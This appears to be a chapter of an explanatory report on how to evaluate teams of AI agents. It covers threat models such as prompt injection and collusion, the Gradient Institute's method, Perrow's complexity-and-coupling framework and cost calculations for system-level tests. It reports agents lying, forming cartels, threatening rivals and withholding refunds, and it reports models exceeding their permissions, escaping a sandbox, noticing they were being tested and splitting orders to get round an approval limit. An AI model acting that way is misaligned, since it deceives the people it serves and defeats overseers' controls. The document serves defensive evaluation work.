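An evaluator first chooses one of five kinds of scenario: coding, desktop work, web browsing, customer service, or sharing out resources. A configuration file sets the agents' models and roles, who can message whom, what memory they share and when each one acts. The evaluator can then add one of four threats:

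- **Prompt injection:** malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.
- **Compromised agent:** a team member that works for an attacker.
- **Collusion:** agents that secretly cooperate against the system's purpose.
- **Misuse:** a user who asks for something harmful.

There are also four kinds of defence, including adding security warnings to the agents' instructions and using monitors to watch for misconduct. To test a travel team, for example, evaluators could run a customer service scenario without a threat, then with a compromised planner, and then with both a compromised planner and a monitor. They could then add a direct link between the planner and the reviewer and repeat all three tests to see whether the monitor still helps.

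Evaluators should vary the wording of instructions too. When Slocum and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate, the agents asked others for help much more often. A standard framework makes such comparisons easier, but its scenarios may still not resemble a particular company's work.

### What a test report should state

A single failure rate doesn't tell readers which system the evaluators tested or how much the result varied. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording complete traces, the versions of the environment, several variants of the instructions, and any retries or human intervention. Li and colleagues add that evaluators should report how easily models recognise the test. For the travel company, an invented report might contain these entries:

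| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact model versions, instructions and tools; the reviewer sees the employee's request; agents always act in the same order |
| Runs | 400 trips, with 80 for each of five wordings of the planner's instructions; full reset after every trip; no human intervention |
| Wrong bookings | 24 of 400, or 6% (95% confidence interval: 4% to 9%) |
| Spread | 2 to 9 wrong bookings per wording |
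| Payments to the wrong person | None, so the rate could be as high as about 0.75% |
| Signs of awareness | Agents mentioned a test in 48 runs, with 2 wrong bookings; the other 352 runs had 22 |
| Differences from real use | Simulated employees and recorded prices |
| Valid until | Any change to a model, an instruction, a tool or the order of the agents |

Eighty trips per wording are too few to show that the wording matters, since chance alone could produce a range from 2 to 9. The spread is still worth reporting, because a reader who saw only the 6% would not know that the wording might matter.

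### Why component tests are still necessary

A system-level test can show that something is wrong without showing where. To explain their forecasting errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. Because the conversations weren't another model's, any difference from GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the test environment. They traced most of the largest errors to the environment. Without the environment's effect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

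Component tests can also reach situations that rarely arise in the complete system. Slocum and colleagues divided the Hugging Face attack into four steps and tested each one separately, using one live agent and, where needed, simulated messages from others. They ran each model 64 times per step. Asking other agents for help was the hardest behaviour to produce, so most runs might never have reached the later steps in a test of the whole sequence. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and they note that standard tests did not cover most of these behaviours.

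Suppose the travel company's planner makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, the executor follows the plan, and the reviewer misses 10% of such mistakes. Running the whole team 10,000 times would then produce about one failure. Evaluators could instead run only the planner 10,000 times, collect about ten dangerous plans, and write 200 similar ones. If they turned these 200 into bookings for the reviewer, it would miss about 20, which is enough to place its miss rate between roughly 7% and 15%. If the company later replaced the reviewer, it would only have to repeat those 200 tests. Multiplying the planner's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate is reliable only if the written plans are as hard to catch as the real ones and the agents don't influence each other in other ways. Evaluators can check this with a smaller number of complete runs.

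## How do evaluators decide which deployments need system-level tests?

Few companies could afford to test every team of agents as a complete system, so evaluators have to choose which ones to test that way. A company with 200 AI deployments may have a few in which dozens of agents share accounts and memory, and many in which one agent only fills in a form for another. For each deployment, evaluators have to judge how likely a forecast based on component tests is to be wrong and how much damage a wrong forecast could cause.

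### Seven features to look for

| Feature | Why it matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback between agents | Each agent's output changes what the others do next | The forecast is more likely to be wrong |
| Shared resources | Many agents can exhaust a budget or server that one agent would use safely | The forecast is more likely to be wrong |
| Persistent memory | False information or a bad habit can outlast the task in which it began | The forecast is more likely to be wrong, and a short test may miss the problem |
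| Different owners or models | Evaluators may not know how the other agents will respond | The forecast is more likely to be wrong, and a realistic test is harder to build |
| Irreversible actions | Nobody can undo some payments, messages and deletions | The loss is larger |
| Speed relative to human review | Mistakes accumulate before a person notices | The loss is larger |
| Severity of harm | A single failure may injure someone or ruin a company | The loss is larger |

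In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's mistake spread to a group through shared files and persistent memory. The agents were in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A test of o3 alone could have shown that it invents things, but not how the other agents would react.

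A shared environment can also make agents fail together, even if they exchange no messages. Anderson gives the example of an AI company's code repository, where something that leads one agent to misbehave could affect every agent that works there.

Models from different developers share fewer mistakes than copies of one model do, but evaluators know less about how they will respond to one another, which makes some failures harder to predict. Mixing models also doesn't always stop false beliefs from spreading. One spread among the agents in the AI Village even though they ran on several models.

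Stopping a faulty team of agents quickly limits the damage. Suppose a team makes 40 wrong bookings an hour, at $500 each. The company loses $20,000 if someone stops the team after an hour and $480,000 if it runs for a day. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many decisions each human reviewer handles and pausing low-priority agents when the review queue gets too long. They also suggest planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Without this measurement, a company may rely on human review that no longer works.

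A forecast from component tests can be accurate even when a failure would be severe. A single agent that controls a dangerous machine needs thorough testing, but if it never interacts with other agents, testing it with them adds nothing.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems also sort risks by how agents interact, rather than by model or industry. Their recurring patterns include strong coupling, shared resources and feedback that reinforces a group's beliefs, according to *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, an article on the cybersecurity news site Help Net Security. They apply these patterns to two scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system. The scenarios show how failures could develop but provide no evidence of how often they do.

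### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow had sorted technologies in a similar way in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room made it appear closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

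Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and coupling. A system has high interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see at the time. A system is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little opportunity to pause, improvise or substitute another part.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
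| Simple, predictable interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear plant |

Perrow expected occasional serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

In a team of agents, feedback, shared resources and persistent memory increase complexity, which makes predictions from component tests less reliable. Fast, irreversible actions tighten the coupling, which leaves less time to limit the damage. Like a university, a team of research agents might often behave unexpectedly without doing much harm, because people read its reports before acting on them.

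Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgement, without a scale that others could use to check his placements. He also did not think more testing would solve the problem in the most dangerous cases, and he argued for abandoning nuclear power. A company can often follow a milder version of this advice by giving each agent its own account, slowing down payments or removing a link between agents, and may then not need the test.

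### The Gradient Institute's method

In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, set out a method for a company that controls all the agents in its system.

Evaluators first match the system to one of four typical settings, based on who can communicate with whom, how the agents divide up goals, how often they exchange information, what each one specialises in, and whether they remember past work. Each setting has the risks of the simpler ones and adds or increases others.

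| Setting | Example | Failures that become more prominent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task | Sorting email | Unreliable work |
| An orchestrator assigns tasks to specialists | Research that combines several databases | Spreading errors, misunderstandings, shared blind spots |
| A group works on one problem without a leader | Finding the cause of an infrastructure failure | Conformity, wrong assumptions about what others know or will do |
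| Agents have separate, lasting tasks | Agents for personnel, finance and IT | Conflicts between goals |

An error can spread from one agent to others even when the others respond sensibly to the information they receive. In a hypothetical example from the report, a forecasting agent misreads sales of 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A second agent then orders materials for the larger number, a third books overtime at the factory, and a fourth reserves trucks.

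In another example, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to keep cash free. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, but both agents meet their targets and would pass if tested separately.

Evaluators then choose a measurement for each likely failure:

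- **Spreading errors:** They plant one wrong number and add up what it costs by the end.
- **Misunderstandings:** They search the agents' messages for ambiguous terms and ignored questions.
- **Shared blind spots:** They give every agent the same unfamiliar cases and compare the answers.
- **Conformity:** They show an agent invented answers from its peers and record how often it abandons a correct answer.
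- **Wrong assumptions about others:** They have each agent predict what the others will do next, and check the predictions.
- **Conflicting goals:** They simulate months of decisions and compare each agent's success with the company's.

Several of these measurements need only one live agent. The report also describes benchmarks of individual agents as the main way to assess competence, so the method combines component tests with tests of the whole system.

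The tests take place in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a limited pilot with extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, evaluators should find out why before they continue. The extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely.

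Finally, the company considers how many people a failure could reach, how fast it would develop, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it would trigger other failures. Reid and colleagues leave it to the company to decide which risks to accept. Evaluators can therefore use the method to decide what to look for and how to measure it, but not when a test is worth running.

### Who controls the agents?

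The 2025 method assumes that one company controls every agent. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to three levels of control:

- **Singular governance:** One organisation controls all the agents and can test them together.
- **Federated governance:** Several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as in a marketplace. Each can test its own agents but needs the others' cooperation to test the whole.
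- **Open environments:** Agents meet on the public internet, where no authority governs them all. No one can assemble the complete system in advance.

A company can misjudge whether its deployment needs system-level tests. A customer service system built for people becomes part of a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent to deal with it. The company's earlier tests do not cover this larger system, even if the company has changed nothing.

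The report advises evaluators to "test the system, not its components", and to let the agents interact over many rounds. Evaluators should start with few agents and a limited set of actions, and expand the test as they gain confidence.

The report's central claim is that individually safe agents don't necessarily form a safe system. As evidence, it cites a position paper on loan decisions by Bajaj and colleagues. That paper's experiment has serious weaknesses, but studies such as those by Vaid and by Hagag and colleagues support the claim better. They show that component tests can miss serious failures, but not that every system needs a complete test.

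The match between settings and failures in the two reports is mostly expert judgement, though other parts rest on observation. The 2026 report draws on consultations with people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and the AI Village case really happened. But both reports describe data on real failures as scarce. Their table is a sensible list of what to check, but evaluators can't use it to calculate how likely a failure is.

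### Is the test worth its cost?

A system-level test is useful to a decision only if its result could change what the company does. If the company would launch the team whatever the test showed, the test can't prevent any loss. Otherwise, its expected net value is

*q* × *r* × *L* − *C*.

Here *q* is the chance that the component forecast is wrong enough to change the decision, and *r* is the chance that the test would reveal this. *L* is the loss the company would avoid by finding out before launch, minus the cost of fixing the problem. *C* is the cost of the test.

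Suppose the travel company plans to let its agents book and pay without approval. It estimates a 10% chance that the component forecast is badly wrong. A system-level test would have a 60% chance of revealing the problem, and the company would then avoid a loss of $5 million. The test is worth

10% × 60% × $5 million = $300,000.

If it costs $80,000, the expected gain is $220,000. The company should run the test.

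The 10% is the least certain number, because incident records can't show how often component forecasts fail. The company can avoid choosing an exact figure by calculating where the decision would change. With the other numbers fixed, the test pays for itself if *q* is above 2.7%:

$80,000 / (60% × $5 million) ≈ 2.7%.

People can therefore agree to run the test even if one puts the chance at 5% and another at 20%. If their estimates are 1% and 5%, they need to look more closely at the system.

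The company should also compare the full test with cheaper ones. Suppose that tests of pairs of agents would reveal the problem 35% of the time, and that the full test would reveal every problem they do. The full test then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of finding the problem, worth $125,000, which still exceeds its cost. If the pair tests would reveal it 45% of the time, the full test would add only 15 points, worth $75,000, and the company should stop after the pair tests.

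A test can also raise a false alarm. If a system has a 90% chance of being sound, the test wrongly rejects 5% of sound systems, and each wrongful rejection costs $1 million in delays, the expected cost of false alarms is 90% × 5% × $1 million = $45,000. In the original example, this reduces the test's gain from $220,000 to $175,000. For a useful product with little potential for harm, false alarms could cost more than the failures the test prevents.

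The calculation can undervalue a test because a company may count only its own losses. If $4 million of the $5 million loss would fall on customers or strangers and the company ignores it, the test seems to be worth only $60,000, and the company skips it. An average is also a poor guide to disasters that a company could not survive or society would not accept. For these, the company needs to set a maximum acceptable probability of failure, and should not launch unless it can show that the system stays below it.

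### Four deployments

The next table applies the calculation to four kinds of deployment, with two versions of the coding team. All the numbers are invented.

| Deployment | Chance forecast is wrong | Chance test reveals it | Loss avoided | Value of test | Cost of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting ensemble | 1% | 90% | $1 million | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Fixed pipeline | 5% | 80% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
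| Coding team, a person approves releases | 20% | 50% | $300,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Coding team, agents release software themselves | 20% | 50% | $3 million | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Agents of several firms in one market | 40% | 20% | $5 million | $400,000 | $250,000 |

In a **voting ensemble**, several agents answer the same question separately, with no feedback, shared resources or common memory, and a fixed rule counts their votes. If evaluators have recorded every agent's answers to representative questions, they can calculate the result of the vote and don't need a system-level test. They should still check that the software keeps the agents apart and counts the votes correctly. A much larger potential loss would justify the test. For example, if the votes decided on medical treatment and a wrong forecast could cost $100 million, a 1% chance of that error would make the test worth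 $900,000.

In a **fixed pipeline**, one agent might extract information from a document, a second check it, and a third write a reply. Reid and colleagues found that some companies already build systems like this for customers. Often only one agent is active at a time, and each receives the complete original request, which limits misunderstandings. Evaluators can test each stage on real output from the stage before it. A short test of the complete pipeline is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can reveal a mismatch between stages. If the pipeline gains a loop, so that the third agent can send work back to the first, it becomes harder to predict and evaluators should classify it again.

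**Coding team.** Agents that edit the same files constantly affect one another, and a mistake in the plan can shape all the later work. On Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, most teams wrote worse programs than single agents did. But the company can run the finished program before using it. If a person checks each release and can restore the previous version, testing the program may be enough, without a separate study of the team. If the agents can release software to customers themselves, their mistakes could cause a much larger loss. Whether the agents can release software therefore matters more in deciding whether to test the team than how many agents there are.

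**Agents of several firms.** Buying and selling agents respond to one another's offers, may remember past deals, and run on models that their competitors don't know. Walmart has taken a first step towards such a market by using agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. In such a market, the component forecast is unreliable, and so is the system-level test, because no firm can reproduce its rivals' agents exactly. In the table, the test is worth more than it costs, but there is still a 32% chance (40% × 80%) that the forecast is wrong and the test misses the error. The firm therefore also needs spending limits, a gradual launch and a way to stop its agents quickly.

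No single firm has enough reason to pay for a test of the whole market, because the benefits go to everyone in it. The operator of a marketplace is better placed to arrange one, because it already sets conditions for taking part and could also require participants to submit their agents to a joint test.

### What AI companies test before release

AI developers face the same choice when they release a model that customers will build into teams of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found two sources of multi-agent tests, one of which was the system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists multi-agent orchestration among the model's capabilities in that card. A test of that capability can show whether agents complete a task together, but not whether they would cover up another agent's misconduct.

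Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation, shows why developers need tests with several agents. Anderson reports that Claude agents competing in it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The same training might have looked like a success in a test of how well a single agent resists exploitation.

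Since August, developers have added tests that respond to the summer's incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face attack, that measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

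This is a large improvement in an important component. But a score of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. Even 300 runs without a failure can barely rule out a true failure rate of 1%. At that rate, about 200 agents would exceed their limits in an evaluation with 20,000, and some of them might leave messages for the rest.

Anthropic's newer models also stayed inside a sandbox more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

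The same release made the results harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use, and it also relies on monitoring during training, internal records of use and studies of the models' inner workings.

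Both companies' figures give a failure rate for one model, but they can't show how that rate would change after the model reads messages from a hundred others. The companies may run team tests that they don't publish, and some of their multi-agent work appears outside system cards. For example, 45 agents at Anthropic searched for software flaws, but that work measured what a team can achieve, not whether it is safe to release.

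Products are also gaining the features that make component forecasts unreliable. In September, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", agents that run all the time, to the GPT-6 Astra system card. Such an agent can accumulate memories and contacts that no short test includes, so its developer has a stronger reason to test it over weeks and among other agents.

### Duties and advice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

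Although the Code covers models, developers who sign it agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the systems and software into which others will build the model. The tendencies they should consider include colluding and conflicting with other AI systems. As Reid and colleagues note, an appendix also lists features that make a harm worse, including speed, cascading effects and irreversibility. These closely match the features that increase the loss in the calculation above.

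These provisions give a developer reason to test its model among other agents, but they don't require it to test every team that its customers might build. They also don't normally apply to a travel company that assembles a team from models it has bought, though that company may have duties under other laws, such as those on consumer protection or financial services.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends measuring an AI system's performance under conditions similar to those it will be used in. For a team of agents, this means testing the team, at least in part. Drawing on the framework's accompanying playbook, Reid and colleagues recommend planting faults, such as a missing agent, a delayed reply or two tools that contradict each other, at the points where agents hand over work. Evaluators then measure whether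 the system keeps the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers.

The Gradient Institute's reports are advice too, but a company can make advice binding through a contract. For example, a bank could require a supplier to test its agents together with the bank's own before connecting them, and to repeat the test after every model change.

### Should companies test every system whole?

There are good arguments against requiring system-level tests for every multi-agent deployment. Many systems that companies describe as multi-agent have only one active agent at a time, so a system-level test would reveal little beyond what testing each stage separately would. Testing these systems as if they were an open market of agents would take money and attention away from riskier deployments.

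Better components also prevent many system failures. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of errors. For a system like this, a company might gain more by spending its budget on improving the planner than on running more tests of the whole system.

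A passed test can also create false confidence, because the sandbox may differ from real use. If managers cut back on monitoring because of a good result, the company could be less safe than if it had never run the test.

The test itself may be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Evaluators should include this risk in the test's cost. If an $80,000 test has a 2% chance of causing $2 million in damage, its expected cost is $120,000. This risk is a reason to isolate the test properly and begin with a few agents and harmless tools.

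Supporters of system-level tests can accept all of this and still object to testing only the deployments that look risky. Evaluators can sort deployments only by what they know, and the most troublesome connections may be ones they don't know about. OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone, so evaluators who relied on the planned design would have found no feedback between them. If a company never runs system-level tests on the deployments it classifies as simple, it won't learn how often it misclassifies them.

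As a compromise, evaluators can spot-check the deployments they judge low-risk. Suppose the company has classified 150 of its 200 deployments as low-risk. It records a forecast from component tests for each of the 150, then picks 30 at random and tests those as whole systems. If it finds no serious forecasting errors, it can be 95% confident that the same system tests would reveal serious errors in less than about 9.5% of similar deployments. If the tests catch only 60% of serious errors, the upper limit on the share of deployments with such errors, including those the tests miss, rises to about 16%.

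That limit is too high to justify skipping tests where a failure would do serious damage, but it is the company's first estimate of *q* that doesn't depend on opinion. More checks would narrow the estimate. If several companies pooled their results, they could also find out which of the seven features predict a wrong forecast.
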